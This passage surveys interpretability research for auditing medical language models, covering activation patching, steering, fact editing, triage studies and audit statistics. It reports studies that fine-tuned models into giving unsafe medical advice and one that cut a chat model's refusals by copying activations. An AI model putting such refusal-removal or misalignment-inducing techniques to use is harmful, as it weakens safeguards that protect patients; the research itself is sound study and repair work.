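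They then tested the same components outside the selected examples. Strengthening their output by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations on similar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. That is more than a twentyfold increase, but almost 98% of answers still failed the test. Some failed only because of their format, such as by writing "from Document 1" instead of using a bracket.

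In both settings, these components evidently influence whether the model cites. But with several documents, the model must also choose which ones to cite, and a single-document template can't show how it chooses. A medical audit would have the same problem if the auditors tested one drug and one allergy and then drew conclusions about patients with long medication lists.

### Evidence that components carry over

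Other experiments have successfully moved activations between quite different prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used prompts that teach a model a pattern by example, such as three tokens where the first and last match. With one example in the prompt, the model continued this pattern correctly 17% of the time. Patching in the activations of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%. For a pattern where the last two tokens match, accuracy rose from 57% to 93%.

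Transfer can also work in only one direction. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that activations from one kind of sentence could control subject-verb agreement in other kinds about as well as in the same kind, except that activations from the simplest sentences did not work well in more complex ones. Activations from the complex sentences did work in the simplest ones. Auditors usually start with the simplest wording, so this result suggests they should be especially careful about extending those findings to complicated cases.

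The list of important components can differ between contexts even when the model works the same way. In a case study of addition, however, differences in components went together with differences in performance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by importance for 64 kinds of problem, which differed in the number of digits. The rankings fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

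Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models sequences of rare or common tokens to copy and searched for circuits 75 times. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. A circuit found with one kind of token also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

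To check that the method was sensitive enough to detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules and confirmed that the method could distinguish them. Their negative result is therefore fairly convincing for simple copying. An auditor who compares a common drug with a rare one should apply the components found for the first drug to the second and measure the effect, instead of comparing two lists of components.

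In four small Qwen models, ul Islam and colleagues compared the components that support short and long answers about the same facts. They set components to zero to find the smallest set that supported each answer, then divided the number of components shared by the short and long answers by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was 0.316 for facts the model gave correctly both times and 0.272 for facts it gave correctly only once. The small gap may exist partly because a correct and an incorrect answer contain different words. Both figures are below a third, but low overlap does not prove that the model uses separate mechanisms for short and long answers.

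### Interactions that single patches miss

An auditor who has patched two heads separately may not be able to predict what happens when both change, as they might with a new prompt, even if the individual results are exact. Kadu and colleagues explain why using two heads, where the output of the first feeds into the second.

In a simplified numerical version, each head produces one number. Both numbers are 1 in the clean run, and the second head normally copies the first. One hypothesis is that the score is the sum of the two numbers. Another adds an interaction to the sum:

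interaction = (first − 1) × (second − first)

| Intervention | First head | Second head | Score without interaction | Score with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch the first | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch the second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

When the auditor patches only the first head, the second recomputes its output and again matches the first, so the second bracket is zero. When the auditor patches only the second head, the first stays at 1, so the first bracket is zero. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same result for every single-head patch, and only patching both heads distinguishes them.

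Real heads don't copy each other this exactly, so a single patch can provide some evidence of an interaction. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each pair of attention outputs, they used only the recorded activations to calculate the interaction that single patches would probably miss. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both places than when they patched one. These results describe how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, not whether the models contained one.

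To find out whether they do, Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four measurements. The auditor reads the score with both heads clean, with only the first head changed, with only the second changed, and with both changed. In the second measurement, the auditor has to hold the second head at its clean output, whereas in ordinary patching it would recompute. The test value is:

both changed − first changed − second changed + both clean

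Suppose the four scores, in the order of the measurements, are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Changing the second head lowers the score by 1.0 whether or not the first head has changed, so the test value is zero. If the last score were 2.2 instead, changing the second head would lower the score by only 0.3 once the first had changed, and the test value would be 0.7. The effect measured in the original context would then be more than three times the effect in the new one.

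Kadu and colleagues ran this test on one known circuit, the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and the effects carried over well. They paired heads that steer attention away from the repeated name with later heads that copy the remaining name. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the copying head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, averaged over many replacement outputs. The largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. On 24 new prompts, the interaction between the heads was again small in all eight sentence templates.

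This is good evidence that some single-site results hold when something else changes, but it covers a narrow case. The test fixes the copying head's output, whereas in the circuit the earlier heads change where the copying heads attend and therefore what they output. The copying heads are also close to the end of the model, where their outputs add almost directly to the logits, so we would expect only a small interaction. Two medical components in the middle layers might behave quite differently.

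An auditor can't avoid the extra measurements by fitting a curve to the single patches. Kadu and colleagues tried this on the name circuit, and the curve's predictions of the test value were typically wrong by 7.45 logits. Assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

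## Does locating an error make it possible to correct it?

If patching a site in a model changes the answer from wrong to right, the site influences the answer, so it seems that a permanent change there should correct the error. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this sequence from locating to correcting. It points out that diagnosis and control can use the same operation, replacing an activation, and differ only in purpose.

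Activation patching copies an activation from a run that already gives the desired answer. In the amoxicillin pair, patching in the clean activation makes the model answer "No" about a patient with an ibuprofen allergy. This helps locate the preference, but "No" is the wrong answer for that patient. Correcting a real mistake requires a change that produces the right answer to the same question. Researchers have tried rewriting the model's weights, adding an average direction computed from other cases, and copying activations from another version of the model.

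### Editing facts

After locating facts in GPT models, Meng and colleagues built ROME, an editing method that rewrites one feed-forward layer so that the model states a new fact. They chose the layer from patching results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the patching result for a particular fact predicts where an edit of that fact will work.

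The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they repeated the noise test of Meng and colleagues, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. They then edited a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured the rise in that answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

Locating a fact with activation patching gave almost no information about which layer to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger patching effect there (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%.

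Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for the patching result to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact the model retrieves at another. Patching shows where the information is, but that may not be the best place to change it. Their evidence comes from short factual sentences and models that are now old and small.

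Later studies have found that the link between patching effects and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between patching effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the patching effect had faded.

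The location that patching identifies can also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), patching placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence described the tower. Trying a weak version of an intervention first may be a better guide. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a weak intervention predicted the effect of stronger ones far better than location did.

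A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an earlier finding that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes, made its answers more truthful. With the original steering method, steering the chosen heads worked clearly better than steering random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked about as well as training the whole model. None of those five heads had stood out in the probe results.

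In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) located a different error and then tried to correct it. Their models had to carry out simple requests, such as sending a particular draft, but often asked which draft the user meant when only one fitted. In all five model families, the researchers found a layer where changing one direction turned 72% to 100% of these unnecessary questions into correct actions. Changing random directions did so for at most 1 of 74 questions.

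Making the repair permanent was much harder. Retraining only the layers around that site worked reliably in one model family. In three others, ordinary training on the same corrections did better, and in the fifth the result varied between runs. Zavattari and colleagues had written down a rule to predict where the local repair would work, but both that rule and a revised version failed.

### The triage study

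*Interpretability without actionability* is the most detailed attempt to correct medical errors by intervening inside the model. It uses 200 vignettes written by a doctor and 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard that needed action. The models answered in free text, which avoids the distortions caused by making them choose a lettered option, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911".

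Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a probe on layer 23 separated hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers conclude that the model encodes information about the hazards but fails to use it in its output. They then tried four ways to correct this failure.

The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, each of which a user can strengthen or weaken. The other three methods changed activations in Qwen. One strengthened 20 sparse-autoencoder latents associated with hazards. Another, which the study calls activation patching, added a direction at layer 22. The last added a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the doctor's vignettes.

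| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard latents strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Activation patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| "Activation patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
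| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good and was no better than changing random ones. Oddly, the best of the main settings switched off the hazard concepts. The two added directions helped at high strength, but even the best result left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The comparison also doesn't count benign cases that became false alarms, so a direction that only made the model raise more alarms would look like a repair.

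Changing the latents had no effect at all, and neither did changing random latents. The researchers attribute this to later layers compensating for the change, which is possible. But the method also replaces the layer's activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally alter at least some replies, so the intervention may never have been applied.

The study's "activation patching" is a form of steering. The researchers averaged the activations for the 65 detected hazards, subtracted the average for the 79 missed ones, scaled the result to a length of 1, and added a multiple of it to every case. The separator vector uses the same formula one layer later, so the two methods are nearly the same. Neither copies activations between paired prompts, as a patch in the usual sense would do by taking a missed case, finding a version of it that the model recognises as a hazard, and copying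 that version's activations into the missed case at matching positions. The results show that one average direction is not enough, but not whether activations specific to each case would work better.

The direction may also have been poor. The phrase search overlooked replies that addressed the care coordinator, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better search, Qwen's measured detection rate rises from 45% to 73%, leaving 39 misses. The researchers argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But about half of the 79 "misses" used to compute the direction were probably detections that the search failed to recognize, so the direction partly reflects how the model phrased its advice.

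The gap between knowledge and action is therefore smaller than it first appears, and the probe's score also exaggerates it. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the doctor's vignettes, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that only told these two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the first layer measured, before the model had done much processing, so it may rely largely on vocabulary and style. Even if a probe does detect danger, the model's decision might not depend on the information the probe uses. In four of the families that Zavattari and colleagues tested, a probe could tell that a request was clear, but changing that information had no effect on whether the model asked its question.

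*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured a similar gap from the models' written output alone. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The measure and the cases are different, and a model can mention a step without recognising that it is right. Still, the result suggests that the problem persists in stronger models on a smaller scale.

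### Steering on medical exam questions

A second medical study avoids several of these problems. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly in at least 60% of attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The model can evidently answer these questions, so its errors on them should be good candidates for correction.

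Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the residual stream on 1,273 exam questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In three settings that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but the losses cancelled out or outweighed the gains. The same code steered the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure. Adding the general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

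Liu's explanation is that the direction associated with these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer at all. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. A small trained network that could adapt its change to each activation did slightly better than any fixed direction, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104, a gain of 2.8 points. The probe in this study was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, so we shouldn't expect too much from directions of this kind.

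### Copying activations from the original model

A small experiment from August 2026 had much more success. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuning trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. The repair involved running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copying activations from the original into the fine-tuned one. This is activation patching between two models instead of two prompts, a technique that *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced to compare how models keep track of objects.

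The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward layers, 1,008 parts in all. It selected the 200 that the add-on had changed most, patched each one separately, and scored the effect on multiple-choice medical questions. It then combined the best parts one by one, rejecting any that worsened the model's answers to science questions. The final set had 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

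An AI judge that didn't know which method had produced each answer rated the replies to 36 new medical questions.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
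| With an instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads almost restored the original model's behaviour. For instance, the patched model worked out a child's dose from body weight, whereas the fine-tuned model had given a flat 500 mg. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30; the original model gave 24. This search seemed to fail until the researcher allowed a larger drop in the science score.

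In a separate test, the researcher tried to create the bad behaviour by computing the average difference between the two Qwen models' activations and adding this direction to the original model. On multiple-choice questions, the margin of the safe answer over the unsafe one fell from +25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at +19.9. By that score, the model had lost its preference for safe answers. Yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with the random direction. Only two were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction.

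The researcher concludes, on thin evidence, that the behaviour is easier to remove than to install. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 of 15, and adding it to the original lowered the number from 14 to 9, so each change shifted the count by five. The difference is clearer in the unsafe answers, which fell from 12 to 5 after the removal and rose from 0 to 2 after the addition. Nobody tested whether copying the fine-tuned model's 17 heads into the original would make it unsafe. The experiment also used a single random seed, involved no clinicians, and did not include 17 random heads as a comparison for its written answers.

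Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made that comparison in a smaller Qwen model. Training on bad medical advice had also made this model give harmful answers to questions outside medicine. Copying five selected heads from the original model lowered the rate of such answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, while copying random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 33.5%. The effect was much larger in models trained on risky financial advice (50.7% to 12.5%) and dangerous sports advice (41.7% to 11.1%), where copying random heads barely changed the rate or slightly raised it. These results rest on nine test prompts with 16 answers each, again rated by an AI judge. They suggest that the choice of heads matters, but the repair of the medical model was only partial.

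### Restoring an answer and creating one

In the copying experiments, the original model already answered the questions well, so it could supply a suitable activation for every new prompt. In the triage study, no available earlier version of Qwen was known to catch the emergencies that Qwen missed, so the study had to use an average activation over other patients instead.

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) provides direct evidence that a fixed direction can't replace activations computed for the specific prompt. Sharma and Trivedi copied the whole residual stream at one layer from an original model into its fine-tuned version. In Llama-2-7B, whose chat version normally refuses harmful requests, this cut refusals to 28%. Adding a fixed direction, the average difference between the two models at that layer, left refusals at 94%, and adding random noise of the same size left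 them at 98%. Copying activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish.

Their results also explain why restoration is relatively easy. The later layers of a fine-tuned model can still process the original model's activations much as the original would. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) summarises other evidence that fine-tuning often reuses the model's existing abilities or adds a thin wrapper around them. However, when Sharma and Trivedi copied activations in both directions between the two models, some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

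A successful repair seems to need both a source of correct activations and an intervention detailed enough to transfer them. The original Qwen model answered the medical questions well, but removing a single direction still produced only 10 safe answers out of 36. Liu's model could usually answer its questions too, but fixed directions didn't help. When a wrong hint changed MedGemma-27B's correct answers, steering repaired only about a fifth of them.

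Even then, a repair can undo more than intended. Sharma and Trivedi tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Copying the original model's activations at layer 20 cut harmful answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%, but raised the quality of medical advice only to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original. Copying at deeper layers also restored the medical score, but the original model then does much of the computation. The method also requires running both models, so a hospital might as well use the original unless the fine-tuned version has learned something useful that the repair preserves.

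### Corrections that need no location

Some of the simplest corrections don't use the model's internals. In the August experiment, adding a few safe example answers to the prompt produced 23 safe replies out of 36, more than twice as many as removing a direction, though nine replies were still unsafe. Liu raised exam accuracy by 7.4 percentage points by sampling ten answers to each question and choosing the most common one, which requires ten times as much computation.

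Instructions are less dependable. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) told models how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary admission. GPT and DeepSeek models followed these priorities closely when they reasoned before answering. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5.4 still followed them, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their decisions. Zavattari and colleagues found that their models needed more human supervision when given an instruction meant to reduce unnecessary questions.

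A probe can also be useful without correcting any errors, by flagging answers for a person to check. When Liu let the model withhold the 40% of answers that the probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. That gain is modest given how many questions were left for someone else, and more than a quarter of the answers the model did give were still wrong.

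## What must an audit check and report?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells patients to seek emergency care when they need it. The first prompt of a pair reads: "I fell and hit my head an hour ago, but I feel fine. I take warfarin every day. Should I go to the emergency department now? Answer:". Warfarin thins the blood and makes bleeding inside the skull more likely, so doctors usually send such a patient to hospital even without symptoms. The second prompt replaces warfarin with loratadine, a hay fever drug. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

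### Fixing the claim

Before running anything, the auditor should write down a claim the audit can test and a rule for what counts as a failure. One such claim is that a particular version of the model, with particular developer instructions, tells adults who take a blood thinner and have hit their head to go to the emergency department now. No set of pairs can show the broader claim that a model is "safe for triage".

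The rule matters because written advice is often conditional. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues searched 720 free-text replies for key phrases and found that 60% made emergency care depend on information the model hadn't been given, such as a blood glucose reading. Under the claim above, a model fails if it tells the warfarin patient to seek emergency care only if a headache develops. An auditor who decides how to score such replies after reading them can raise or lower the failure rate.

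The auditor also has to count how often the model recommends more urgent care than a patient needs, since a model that told everyone to go to hospital would never miss an emergency. In the Mount Sinai study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool did this in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it told none of those patients to go to the emergency department.

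Any claim about where the preference arises is separate, for example the claim that the residual stream at the drug's name carries the difference between the two prompts.

### Validating the pairs

Clinicians have to confirm the right answer to both prompts. The three doctors at Mount Sinai did this independently, using guidelines from 58 professional bodies. Clinicians also need to check every reworded version. A doctor checked the 60 rewritten cases for Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues without seeing the models' answers, and rejected eight. Four of those had softened the signs of urgency, and one had added that the patient had no lab results.

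Leaving a fact out can change the right answer too. The Mount Sinai cases came with and without test results, and both versions kept the same urgency level. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues object that someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, so a realistic case without one would describe a different patient.

Some extra prompts help rule out shortcuts. If the warfarin patient has only grazed a knee, the answer should be "No", and a model that reacts only to the word "warfarin" will get this wrong. Another version can add that a friend thinks it's nothing, since such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations in borderline Mount Sinai cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. Patients may also mention warfarin only in a later message, so *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, tests advice at several stages of disclosure.

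### Choosing sites on one set of questions and testing them on another

Before patching, the auditor checks the option mass, which is the total next-token probability of the permitted answers at the scored position. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (November 2026) required an option mass of at least one half in at least 99% of the trials in each condition.

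The study illustrates the next steps well, although "help" here means a model consulting an expert, not a patient seeking care. Models could answer a multiple-choice question by writing a digit from 1 to 4, or write 5 to consult an expert and lose points. The score was the log-probability of 5 minus that of the most probable answer digit. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer earned fewer points than a wrong answer from the model itself. Seven open models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

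The researchers then patched three of these models to find activations that carry the effect of a change in the cost or its wording. They searched eight layers at three token positions, using 128 calibration questions. They chose one layer at the number stating the cost and one at the last token of the prompt, then tested only those on 512 new questions from a different dataset.

Using separate questions to find a place and to measure its effect matters because the search covers 24 places in each model. Even if none had any effect, one would score highest by chance, and measuring it on the same questions would overstate its effect. A chance effect should disappear on new questions.

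*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), goes further and includes a private test set that method developers never see. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, this set contains names that do not occur in the public data. In the head injury audit, the auditor could hold back some blood thinners, such as apixaban, and test whether a site found with warfarin also matters for those drugs.

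### Statistical controls

Replacing an activation with itself should leave the score unchanged. If the score changes, the code has a bug. This check won't detect that two prompts are misaligned, because it copies each activation back to where it came from.

A random change of equal size at the same place shows how much any disturbance there moves the score. If the patch raises the score by 2.0 and the random change raises it by 0.4, the controlled effect is the difference, 1.6. The help-seeking study also subtracted the random effect.

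Patching in both directions tests whether the effect depends on what the auditor copies. Activations from the warfarin run should raise the score in the loratadine run, and activations from the loratadine run should lower it in the warfarin run. A patch that favours "Yes" whatever its content will fail one of these tests. But if the warfarin run scores 3.0 and the loratadine run scores −2.0, a patch that only destroys the preference moves both scores towards zero and passes both tests, so the auditor also needs the random control.

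Confidence intervals should reflect the number of questions, not the number of runs. The usual method is the bootstrap. The auditor randomly draws the same number of questions as in the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each question together, and recalculates the average. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues did this when they tested 23 new orders of the answer options on 60 cases. If all 23 runs of a case gave the same result, treating the 1,380 runs as independent would make the interval almost five times too narrow.

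Testing many sites produces false positives. The help-seeking study ran 72 tests, one for each combination of three models, two positions, three kinds of change, two sets of prompts and two directions. At the usual 5% threshold, 72 patches with no effect would produce 3.6 "significant" results on average. A p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one measured if the patch does nothing. The study used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, the next no more than 0.05/71, and so on until one fails.

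To calculate a p-value, the researchers assumed that a useless patch is as likely to raise the score on a question as to lower it. They randomly flipped the signs of the effects in 2,000 rounds and counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. The smallest p-value this can normally give is about 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005, which just passes the significance threshold. With 1,000 rounds, even the strongest effect would have failed, so an auditor should work out the number of rounds in advance.

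### What the help-seeking patches showed

The 72 tests form 36 comparisons, each with two directions. In 18 of the comparisons, both directions had a significant effect of the predicted sign. Introducing a cost had an effect at both positions in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Describing the cost as a waiting time had an effect at the last token in all three models, but not at the number.

This is solid evidence that the chosen activations influence the decision score. It is weaker evidence of how the models reach the decision, because much of the relevant information has to arrive at the last token anyway. The significance tests also apply to the score, which can change without changing the choice.

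The sites in the other 18 comparisons may still affect the answer, since a real effect can be too small to detect. Sometimes a null result follows from the model's design. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers stored about each token, so a patch at layer 23 or later can't affect the answer unless it is at the last token. An auditor should report all the comparisons and say which of them could have had an effect. Patching the strongest sites together as well as separately would show whether they interact.

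### Comparing with written answers

The auditor now removes "Answer:", lets the model reply freely several times to each prompt, and has people or language models judge the replies. In the replication by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the replies to the patient-style messages. A doctor then reviewed 15 contested replies and agreed with at least one judge about what each reply recommended. However, the doctor's own view of the right urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of them. An audit should therefore report separately what the model advised and whether clinicians think that advice was right.

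Many replies also ask the patient questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance and letting the model ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

If the score favours "Yes" for 297 of 300 warfarin prompts, but the model's free replies recommend hospital for only 280, the auditor should report both numbers and read every case where the score and the reply differ. The auditor can replace the logit difference with a sequence margin if whole sentences are easier to compare than "Yes" and "No", but must also compare that margin with the free replies.

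### Rare failures

An audit should give the number of scores below zero and list the lowest ones, because the average can stay high when the model gets a few prompts wrong. If 297 of the 300 prompts have a logit difference of 4.0 and three have −2.0, the average is still 3.94, but the model prefers the wrong answer for three patients who may be bleeding.

Triage errors can also cancel out in an average. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* numbers the four levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. An average of zero could mean that every answer was correct, or that ratings that were too high offset ratings that were too low. The study's main result is instead the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated too low.

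A model can do well overall and still make a serious error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation 88.7% of the time but badly underestimated one of 50 high-risk cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash badly underestimated three, and Grok 4.1 five. Even the difference between one and five was not statistically significant, because 50 cases are too few to compare rare events.

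When an audit finds no failures at all, the number of cases limits what it can claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The table gives the exact values.

| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
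|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a failure rate below 1%, the auditor needs to test about 300 different emergencies with no failures, or about 475 with one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an audit of 300 emergencies will find no failures 74% of the time. Pairs that the auditor excluded from patching because the model ignored the drug still count toward the failure rate.

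The independence requirement is difficult to meet. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies would give a bound of 2.3% on the failure rate if they were independent, but they covered many versions of only four conditions, including stroke and anaphylaxis. If all versions of a condition succeed or fail together, there are really four cases, and the bound is 53%. The right bound is probably between the two.

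Another result from Mount Sinai shows that closely similar versions of a case can produce different responses. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The average of 50% across all 32 versions would hide this difference.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case the auditor sampled. Auditors should search for hard cases too, because this finds failures faster, but the failure rate among those cases doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

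### A proposal for standardised review

Nobody currently has to check interpretability experiments against a common standard before others rely on them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that the studies' methods made the two explanations impossible to compare.

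They propose that researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could respond at any time after publication. The community would turn what it learns there into guidelines. Software would also record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, so a claim loses support when one of them fails. On such a platform, readers might have caught the arithmetic errors in Bahador's epilepsy study soon after it appeared.

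Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors obtain the code and the exact model version, read the prompts, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main results. They then notice that the study scored only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure logit difference instead, several components that the study called important have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the central claim. Replication alone would not have revealed this, because it repeats the original choice of score. The example covers only the label, but an audit of a chatbot would also have to compare the label with the advice the model writes.

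Lan and colleagues discuss five objections, one of which is that if an intervention works, nobody needs a standard for explaining why. They reply that someone still has to define what "works" means and test it on realistic cases. That is true, but it supports standards for testing behaviour more than standards for interpretability. A hospital that only wants to know whether patients get the right advice may not need a patching study.

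Other critics might say that standards would restrict research, or that good practice is too hard to define. But the guidelines would set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision, and ask researchers to state their uncertainty where no clear threshold exists. Critics might also object that the field is too young or changes too fast. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts would expose disagreements and that basic techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. *MIB* supports their answer, since it already compares methods on fixed pairs of prompts with an agreed score.

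The practical obstacles seem more serious. The platform needs many active reviewers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited them. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't patch a model that a company offers only through an app or a programming interface, and some interfaces don't return token probabilities. The help-seeking study surveyed 46 models and, where token probabilities weren't available, restricted the reply to the permitted digits or asked for an answer in a fixed format. These methods show which answer the model chose but not how close the decision was.

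An auditor can estimate the odds by asking the same question many times. With a logit difference of 3.0, about 47 of 1,000 replies would be "No", assuming the model writes only "Yes" or "No" and samples in proportion to their probabilities. With a difference of 8.0, probably none of the 1,000 would be "No", and the auditor could say only that the preference for "Yes" is strong.

If the auditor cannot patch a model directly, the developer could run the auditor's patches and return the results. Patching a similar open model is not a substitute, because components and even answers differ between models. The auditor would need to keep the test questions secret until the method is final, as *MIB* does, and include controls with known results, such as copying a whole layer.

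### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act treats emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to Lan and colleagues, the accompanying guidance acknowledges that the Act does not make clear how much transparency it requires. Under the Act, providers are also expected to declare how accurate a high-risk system is and by what measure. Results from validated pairs and written replies could contribute to that declaration. Patching could help explain the output, but Article 13 does not require it, and a recovery value for layer 12 would not help a nurse decide whether to trust a recommendation.

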